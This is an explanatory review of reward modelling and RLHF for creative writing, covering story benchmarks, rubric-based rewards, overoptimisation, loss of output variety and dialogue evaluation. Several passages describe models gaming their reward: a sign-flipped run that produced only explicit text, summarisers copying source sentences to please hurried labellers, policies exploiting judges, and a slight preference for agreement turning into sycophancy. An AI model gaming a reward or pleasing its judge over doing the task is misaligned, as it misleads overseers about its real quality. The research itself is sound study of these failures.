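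During one run, a coding mistake flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that labellers would like least. This would normally produce gibberish, because the flipped objective also rewards the model for moving away from ordinary language. But the same mistake flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the model's English fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

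Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise, using 60,000 human choices. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The models had learnt to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and hurried labellers could easily check for it, so they probably rewarded it more than the researchers wanted. Stories have no source to copy from, but their raters can also rely on quick checks.

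### WritingPreferenceBench

Almost anyone can spot a happy sentence. Recognising a good story is harder, and two benchmarks disagree about how well models do it.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the easy clues. For their WritingPreferenceBench benchmark, 20 language models answered requests in 51 categories, from poetry and science fiction to slogans and meeting minutes. A filter discarded the roughly 15% of replies that had serious errors or ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the texts did not differ too much in length. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

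The researchers then checked how often various models chose the same text as the annotators. Some were generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict, whereas a standard reward model only outputs a score.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Fourteen LLM judges with no special training | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |
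| Three generative reward models | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |

Generative reward models averaged 64.6% accuracy across the three models and two languages that Ying and colleagues tested, about 12 points above standard reward models. The paper reports 81.8% accuracy and a lead of 29 points, but these figures rely on one model's result in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese.

The best model's training probably contributed more to this lead than its written reasoning did. Another generative reward model of the same size scored only 56.8% in English, below the best standard reward model. LLM judges that reason at length before answering did no better than the other LLM judges, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English.

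The benchmark has some weaknesses. One of the four standard reward models was made for mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The texts were only loosely matched for length, and the preferred English texts varied in length three times as much as the rejected ones. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre seems to contain only 11 pairs. This weakens a finding that Ying and colleagues emphasize, that some models' accuracy ranges from 18% to 82% between genres. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. These problems do not account for the standard reward models' poor results, which are little better than chance when both texts are competent.

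### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, and the training set has 43,827 pairs.

Raw vote counts would make poor labels because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more votes had appeared later. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a vote gap of at least 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without the length step reached 70% accuracy but mostly preferred the longer story. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy stalled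 at 65%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge without further training, picked the story with more votes 73% of the time. Reward models trained on LitBench, including a standard one with 8 billion parameters, reached 78%.

Some of the gap between the benchmarks comes from this training, since nobody had trained the reward models in WritingPreferenceBench on its annotators' taste. But the pairs themselves must also differ, because judges without this training score differently on the two benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench.

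The LitBench pairs are probably easier to judge than those in WritingPreferenceBench. Amateurs wrote the LitBench stories, and when Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found many losing stories dry or confusing. In WritingPreferenceBench, capable language models wrote both texts and a filter removed the bad ones, so judging the remaining pairs means telling original writing from competent writing.

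The labels also measure different things. Winning stories on Reddit often had a twist or a good joke, which a model can learn to detect. But votes also reflect the writer's reputation, the time of posting and the mood of the forum, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. Annotators scoring creativity may value other qualities. Some judges' pretraining data may also include the Reddit stories, although the test set uses only stories from 2023 onwards to reduce this risk.

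### Training a judge to give reasons

On LitBench, a generative reward model that answered only "A" or "B" reached 78% accuracy, but adding written reasoning before the answer lowered this to 72%. The model learnt to write this reasoning by imitating GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% as a judge, so it may also have learnt GPT-4.1's mistakes.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used a method that guards against this:

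1. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, without giving reasons.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair, once in each order. The researchers kept the roughly 1,400 pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice, and fine-tuned a smaller model on those analyses.
3. GRPO trained that model on the remaining pairs. An analysis earned +1 if it ended in the screenwriters' verdict and −1 if it did not. Extra pairs came from cases where several leading models agreed with one another in both orders.

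The third step rewards reasoning that leads to the right verdict, regardless of how the reasoning sounds. Li and colleagues also scaled the rewards so that training concentrated on what the model had not yet mastered. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers counted one and a half times as much, and confident correct answers counted half as much.

The finished judge agreed with human judgements 68% of the time. Li and colleagues used it as the reward for a 72-billion-parameter story model, and report that the trained model's stories were better overall than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that is wrong about a third of the time can still be useful if its errors are not all biased in the same direction.

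### Comparing a model's stories with one another

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each story, but a judge that compares two stories doesn't score either one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the rewards from comparisons within the group of replies that GRPO already generates. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, writes eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the model from before training compares them in pairs. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a story with five wins gets 5/7, or 0.71. Since every win is another story's loss, the average reward is always 0.5, and the policy cannot raise all the rewards together by finding something the judge overrates.

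It may seem odd that a small model can improve by consulting a copy of itself. The method relies on the same intuition as RLHF itself, that judging is easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues work out how much quality improves if the model writes two stories and the judge picks one. When the judge is equally reliable on every pair, the result is

gain = average difference in quality × (probability of picking the better story − ½)

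Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.2 on average, and a judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The average gain over picking at random is (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04. Under idealised assumptions, a small training step raises average quality in proportion to this gain.

The formula also shows how such training can stall. The first factor shrinks to zero if the model's stories become equally good or equally bad, and the second shrinks to zero if the judge can no longer tell which story is better. If the policy finds stories that the judge wrongly prefers, the second factor turns negative and training makes the writing worse, which is overoptimisation again.

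On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares short stories, the model trained on pairwise comparisons with a fixed rubric had a win rate of 69.6% against its starting point. Training on separate scores for each story gave 57.5%. However, the pairwise method needs many comparisons, rising from 28 for eight stories to 120 for sixteen, and the judge has to repeat them for every criterion.

### Good prose that breaks the word limit

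Creative requests often come with conditions, such as a word limit or a rhyme scheme. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards from two models, a reward model that scores the quality of the writing and a second model that checks whether the reply met the conditions. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each reward.

Suppose four stories have quality scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first is over the word limit. The average is 0.6, so on quality alone GRPO would make the first story more probable. A fixed penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.7 and the average to 0.55, so GRPO would still make it more probable. The penalty has to exceed 0.4 before the story falls below the average. In a group with more even scores, a much smaller penalty would be enough, and 0.4 would outweigh the differences in quality.

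Liao and colleagues therefore adjust the weight of the check within each group so that a reply that breaks a condition always scores below average. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test Meta used for its character chatbots, rose from 83.4% to 86.7%, and experts also judged the writing better. However, a reply that misses the word limit by a sentence is penalized however good it is, which suits a magazine with a fixed page better than someone who mentioned a length in passing.

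### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric replaces the single question of whether a story is good with several narrower ones. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, have a language model write a separate rubric for every request:

1. The model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that would matter for this request. At least half must be specific to it.
2. It merges those that overlap and keeps five to eight.
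3. For each quality, it describes several levels of performance, with two points to a level. For an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the writer explains the connection.

An LLM judge then scores a reply on every quality, and the reward is

reward = sum of the scores ÷ sum of the maximum scores

A reply that scores 8 out of 10, 6 out of 10 and 12 out of 16 gets a reward of 26/36, or 0.72. The third quality counts for more because its scale is longer. The merging in the second step also affects the weighting, because if "vivid imagery" and "sensory detail" both stay on the list, the reward counts nearly the same thing twice. Qualities that nobody listed add nothing to the reward.

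Writer-R1 also shows the policy the rubric along with the request. For new requests, a small model trained on the earlier rubrics supplies the rubric. The policy is first trained to imitate the reply that scores highest on the rubric out of five from a larger model, and then trained by reinforcement learning with the rubric score as its reward.

The table shows results on WritingBench, a test of 1,000 writing requests that a specialised language model scores.

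| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Score (0–1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation, without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in a single step | 0.719 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in three steps | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Careful rubrics made a large difference, but careless ones were no better than none during imitation. Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. Most of Writer-R1's total gain of 0.182 therefore came before reinforcement learning, from imitating well-chosen replies and from having a checklist to follow when writing.

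### Criteria that every story satisfies

Writer-R1 keeps the rubric for each request fixed throughout training, but some criteria stop being useful as the policy improves. Suppose the policy writes four ghost stories, and the rubric has two criteria worth up to 2 points each. All four include everything the user asked for.

| Story | Includes what the user asked for | Vivid detail | Reward | Difference from average |
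|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | +0.19 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

The first criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. Only vivid detail then affects training, and three of the stories score the same on it. The first criterion could instead take points off for strange events that the ending never explains.

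| Story | No unexplained events | Vivid detail | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The stories have not changed, but the first one now comes out ahead because its plot makes sense.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of replacement while training models to write video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts covered everything in the request. Under a new criterion about explanations, a script whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks, while one that revealed the ghost was really a fear of failure got none because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

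When every script in a group gets full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes a new criterion to replace it. Another model then rescores the same scripts before the policy learns from them. Criteria that every script fails stay in place, since they may describe something the policy still has to learn. In 78% of cases, the scripts no longer all got the same score under the new criteria.

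Replacement criteria that named a flaw worked better than ones that named a merit. On a fixed test scored out of 100, the score was 72.0 with fixed rubrics, 74.0 with new merit criteria and 75.8 with new flaw criteria. Tian and colleagues suggest that naming a flaw leaves the writer free to fix it in any way. The gains were much smaller on ordinary writing tasks, where the WritingBench score rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also marked the script test, which could favour the method.

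### Adding criteria one at a time

A policy may stop meeting a criterion once it is dropped from the reward. Rubric Curriculum RL keeps old criteria in the reward as it adds new ones. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story fulfils the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

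The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps based on an experiment in which they trained each model on a single criterion. Scores on that criterion kept rising for all 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. For instance, training a model only on plot coherence will, past some point, make other qualities of its stories worse.

The full method reached a win rate of 73.9% on FictionBench. Most of this came from the pairwise comparisons, which reached 69.6% with a fixed rubric. Adding the criteria gradually but scoring each story separately gave only 55.7%. The order of the criteria hardly mattered, as three random orders did at least as well as the planned one, which runs from basic craft to originality. On health questions, where a judge can easily check whether a reply lists side effects, most of the improvement came from adding criteria gradually,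 and pairwise comparisons added little.

Training against fixed rubrics led to familiar signs of overoptimisation. Stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray non-English tokens. A KL penalty is the usual remedy, but when Motwani and colleagues added one to the full method, the win rate on FictionBench fell to 50.5%, level with the starting model, and the gains on two other writing tests shrank.

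### Learning to write or learning to please the judge

One objection to all these methods is that they teach a model to satisfy a judge, which may have little to do with writing well. Testing the model with a different LLM judge does little to answer this objection, because language models share some preferences. On the English play and film scripts in WritingPreferenceBench, 13 of the 14 LLM judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time. There seem to have been only 23 such pairs, but if the judges had been guessing, about half of them should have agreed with the annotators more than half the time.

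Results from human readers are better evidence.

| Study | Readers | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Three professional annotators, 500 pairs each | The trained model and its starting point | 70.5% preferred the trained model |
| Tian and colleagues | Five doctoral students in computer science, 60 pairs | Changing rubrics and fixed ones | 70.8% preferred changing rubrics, counting ties as half |
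| Liao and colleagues | Experts | Pairs of replies to requests from the team's own benchmark | 72.75% win rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four experts | Scores for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after training | Rose from 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Fein and colleagues | 46 crowdworkers | The reward model's favourite and least favourite story | 56.4% preferred the favourite |

Readers do notice an improvement, and the first result is the hardest for the sceptic to explain away. The judge was a copy of the small model in training, so it was no better at evaluating stories than that model. It contributed by checking thousands of stories against a list of criteria that people had chosen.

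The gains for Rubric Curriculum RL and Writer-R1 are relative to the small models they started from, however, and a model can improve a great deal on such a low baseline and still write dull fiction. The experts who scored Writer-R1 used the same criteria as the LLM judges, so their scores confirm that the model meets those criteria but are little evidence that the criteria are the right ones.

The last row is more discouraging. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and readers compared the two that the LitBench reward model had ranked first and last. Even then, they only slightly preferred the one ranked first. The reward model was also close to chance on four out of five tests from other researchers, most of which used expert edits and judgements of mainly AI-written text. It predicts Reddit votes 78% of the time, but it has learnt what one forum likes in stories by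 people, and Fein and colleagues may be too hopeful in proposing it as a guide for models that write.

LLM judges also differ on how much a model has improved. On another creative writing test, GPT-5.2 chose stories from the model trained with Rubric Curriculum RL over the starting model's in 69% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 59%. But when Claude scored the stories one at a time, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average than the starting model.

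Human readers also disagree about stories, so any reward will reflect someone's taste. A rubric at least puts that taste in writing, so people can dispute it. The criteria in Rubric Curriculum RL favour stories that show rather than tell, avoid stating a moral and leave some mystery unresolved. These are conventions of modern literary fiction, and a fable by Aesop would lose points on all three. Writer-R1 writes new criteria for each request, which could give the fable a fairer score, but the criteria for a good fable then come from a language model.

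## Infinity-Chat and the loss of variety in replies

A policy can learn to write good stories and still write nearly the same one every time. A reward that scores each story separately gives sixteen copies of a good story the same total as sixteen different, equally good stories. This repetition is a problem for someone who wants ten names for a café, or for a teacher whose thirty pupils all ask a chatbot for an opening line, though it hardly matters for a question with one right answer.

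Variety can shrink in three ways. A model may give similar replies each time it receives the same prompt, or write in the same manner whatever the prompt. Different models may also give the same replies, so switching chatbots doesn't add variety.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF compared

An early controlled comparison comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO and a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers scored variety in three ways:

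- **Wording:** how many different runs of one to five words the summaries contained, adjusted for length.
- **Meaning:** how far apart the summaries' embeddings were. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common.
- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradicted one another, as judged by another model.

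They measured variety within a prompt by scoring the 16 summaries of each post together and averaging the scores over posts. They measured variety across prompts by taking one summary of each post and scoring those summaries together.

RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among outputs for the same prompt, but reduced it much less across prompts. Best-of-16 sampling with a reward model did not reduce variety across prompts on these two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain that loss. The logic score barely changed in either case. But GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's.

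When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β, both quality and variety among outputs for the same prompt fell, although a larger penalty should preserve more of the reference model's variety. They do not explain this result. Their diversity results cover only summaries. In initial tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference, possibly because the diversity measures suit short texts.

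### Real requests with many good answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, built the Infinity-Chat dataset from real user requests. They started with 37,426 short English prompts from WildChat and used GPT-4o to select those with many possible good answers. The dataset has 26,070 open-ended requests, of which 58% are for creative content and 15% are for brainstorming. Some requests fall into several categories.

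The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely tokens. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

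Replies from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, reached 0.81. Two versions of Qwen, when asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how similar such replies look, using replies from 43 of the original models. They separated ideas in two ways: grouping the embeddings and having a language model label each reply's main idea.

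| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety. Real pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some convergence remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

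The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of replies, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original replies, 90.2% contained the river and 3.3% involved weaving, with the rest spread over many other images. The description of two main groups was therefore wrong, but the replies were, if anything, more concentrated than it implied. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because it produced the least variety within a model of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

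People might also compare time to a river, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. Neither team has a set of human replies to compare with the models' replies. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Models clearly repeat themselves, but we don't know whether they do so more than a crowd of people would.

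Newer models show no obvious improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on the twelve topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

### Equal ratings, unequal rewards

Preference datasets usually have only a few judgements per item, which hides disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 per item, for a total of 31,250. For each of 50 requests, annotators rated 15 replies from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of replies. The annotators often disagreed widely about which reply was better.

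The researchers then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models and four LLM judges. The scores correlated less with the human ratings for replies that people rated about equally and for replies that people disagreed about most.

Part of this drop occurs because noise in the human ratings lowers correlations more when replies are similar in quality. Suppose individual ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the average of 25 ratings is typically off by about 0.2. If the replies' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of 0.93 with the measured averages. If the replies were closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation would fall to 0.60. Lower correlations on such replies are therefore weak evidence that a judge is worse at rating them.

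The more serious problem arises in training. Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models can give quite different scores to replies that people like equally well. With a small β, training on even a slight spurious gap in scores can make the model strongly favour one reply, just as it can turn a slight preference for agreement into sycophancy.

### Why optimisation narrows the choice

If training maximised reward alone, a policy that always gave the same top-scoring reply would be optimal, even if a hundred other replies scored just as well. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Diverse Preference Optimization* and note that the KL penalty only partly solves the problem.

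Suppose a reference model compares time to a river in 40% of its replies and to a thief, a glacier and a candle in 20% each. If all four metaphors earn the same reward, the closed-form solution keeps these proportions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) proves that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards, tend to make a concentrated distribution the target of training. On this account, mode collapse, where a model ends up giving mostly the same few replies, can happen even when the optimisation works as intended.

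### A preference for familiar text

The raters may also contribute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that feels familiar, because psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. They write the reward as

r = r_true + α × log π_ref

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness, and log π_ref stands for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters give typical text extra credit. Substituting this into the closed-form solution gives

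π ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

The exponent on π_ref is now greater than 1, which favours replies that were already common. In the example of the four equally good metaphors, the river's share rises from 40% to 57% when α = β (an exponent of 2), and to 91% when α is four times as large as β (an exponent of 5). A small preference for familiar text can therefore make the model favour the most predictable of several equally good answers.

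To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from the HelpSteer dataset with equal correctness ratings. Raters found the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities, and both values are clearly above zero. Some of this effect could be a preference for better writing, because equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organisation, and a clear, well-organised reply may also be more probable. The test also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so neither estimate can be put directly into the formula's exponent.

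### Variety lost before preference training

Jiang and colleagues compared finished chatbots, so their results cannot show which stage of training made the chatbots repetitive. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They measured variety in meaning across 15 tasks, with 16 replies per prompt. The changes are in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety.

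| Olmo 3 model (7 billion parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning. The Think model was fine-tuned on the output of just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, was trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and regained some of the variety. This suggests that the source of the examples affects variety, although the retraining could itself have had an effect.

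Karouzos and colleagues used automatic checks for the reinforcement learning in both full recipes and did not test RLHF with a learned reward. The small effect of their reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of what a reward model for stories would do. Kirk and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that question, because both of their models had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

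On story prompts, an LLM judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but variety in meaning fell by 63%. The Think model's stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's.

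Some loss of variety is harmless. On a coding test, over 90% of the reduction came from producing fewer wrong programs. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* similarly counts only outputs above a quality threshold when it measures variety on open-ended tasks. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as finding more variety among the good outputs of preference-tuned models.

The cause of the similarity between models is even harder to trace. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and training on text from other models may cause it, but they leave the question open. If several developers fine-tune on replies from the same few chatbots, their models will resemble one another before any preference training begins.

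### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt. For example, instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. They reason that a model that strongly favours one joke will give that joke when asked for only one, but will give a range of jokes when asked for a distribution, because a range is the most typical answer to that request.

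*Verbalized Sampling* tests this on several commercial and open models, with 30 replies per prompt. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average similarity), so a higher score means more varied replies.

| Task | One reply at a time | Five replies in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and human raters also found the replies more varied. But most of the gain came from asking for a list, and for jokes the share was nearly nine tenths. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities to a request for many answers worked about as well as the plain request, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 90% of the possible answers and the version with probabilities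 covered 84%.

Asking a model for five answers at once can also slightly lower their quality. An LLM judge rated these answers lower than single replies, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Asking the larger models to reason first, or to give their answers over several turns, removed the drop.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. This spread the embeddings over many more dimensions. Among the replies that a model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. They did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

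These results qualify a claim by Karouzos and colleagues that variety cannot be restored only by changing how a trained model is used. They based this on finding that switching off the Think model's written reasoning didn't help, but they did not try asking for a list. *Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering about two thirds of a pretrained model's variety by prompting, so training had made the recovered replies less likely without removing them.

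### Training on unusual good replies

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, changes which replies DPO learns from. For each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of replies, and a reward model scores them.
2. Replies whose scores are close to the highest become candidates for the winner, and those close to the lowest become candidates for the loser. A setting ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range of scores.
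3. The most unusual candidate becomes the winner and the most common one the loser. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, made of rarer words, or different in the opinion of an LLM judge.
4. The usual DPO loss trains the model on this pair.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, so any score of at least 7 is good enough. A river metaphor that the model writes half the time scores 10, and a glacier metaphor that it rarely writes scores 8. Ordinary DPO would pick the river metaphor as the winner, but DivPO picks the glacier metaphor because it is rarer and its score is good enough.

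In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues had language models generate random people, each with a first name, a city and a job. Any reply in the right format earned the full reward, so all valid replies counted as equally good. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of its people Astrid. DPO on freshly generated replies made the format almost perfect but still reduced variety. Among 10,000 people, an average of 8.5% of the names, cities and jobs were distinct after DPO, compared with 54% after DivPO.

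The results for stories were less favourable. The trained models supplied sets of keywords, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each set, producing 16 paragraphs per title.

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in 16 stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
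| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

DivPO gives more variety than DPO at every setting shown, but with ρ at 30% its quality score is already slightly below the original model's. No setting in the table beats the original model on both measures. Distinct words are also a weak measure of variety in stories, because Olmo's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike. A reward model judged the quality, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the drop in quality or enjoy the variety.

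Two methods from 2026 change the reward instead of the pairs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so a good answer counts for more while it is rare. Training then aims for probabilities proportional to reward, so an answer with a reward of 2 should appear twice as often as one with a reward of 1, instead of crowding it out. MARA, from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, aims for equal probability across all high-reward answers, which would give each of the four metaphors 25%. Its developers report better variety and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. Both methods still rely on the reward to identify good answers, so if a reward model overrates the river, neither can help until the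 model scores the glacier fairly.

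## How people and models rate conversations

Every training method described so far needs some way to tell good replies from bad ones. BLEU, the word-overlap score that CollabLLM used for documents, takes little compute, and translation researchers have long relied on it. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such scores also work for dialogue.

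In one paper's example, someone suggests seeing a film. The person who replied hated the idea and wanted to do something active. A chatbot that agreed and mentioned a new film about Turing would score zero because its reply shares no words with the person's, even though both replies are sensible.

Liu and colleagues asked volunteers from a computer science department to rate 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 replies to technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best word-overlap score had a correlation of 0.36 with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the human ratings. When the researchers split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95.

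That last figure overstates how consistent people are. Each group averaged about a dozen raters, and some replies were easy to mark down because they came from unrelated conversations. Agreement between individual raters was only moderate.

Whole conversations are harder to rate than single replies. A chatbot can be funny but also contradict itself, so a rater has to weigh humor against consistency. A rating also depends on what was said earlier, since a question that would be good at the second turn is a mistake at the sixth if the user has already answered it.

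### Five ways to rate the same chatbots

For *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rate the same chatbots in five ways:

- **Pairwise, per turn:** the worker chats and, after each message, chooses between replies from two chatbots. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, as in Anthropic's interface.
- **Pairwise, whole dialogue:** the worker reads two finished conversations that other people had, and picks the better chatbot.
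- **Pairwise, self-chat:** the same, except that each chatbot has been talking to itself.
- **Single, per turn:** the worker chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is good.
- **Single, whole dialogue:** the same worker gives that chatbot a score from 1 to 5 at the end.

The main chatbot was a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters that had to write at least 20 tokens per reply. Its three opponents were the same model without the minimum length, a model of the same size trained on Reddit but not fine-tuned on dialogue, and a model with 90 million parameters. Workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to, which seemed more human and which was more interesting. The table shows the main chatbot's win rate, averaged over the three questions.

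| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the small model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 79% | 53% | 90% |
| Pairwise, whole dialogue | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| Pairwise, self-chat | 79% | 56% | 64% |
| Single, per turn | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Single, whole dialogue | 61% | 63% | 71% |

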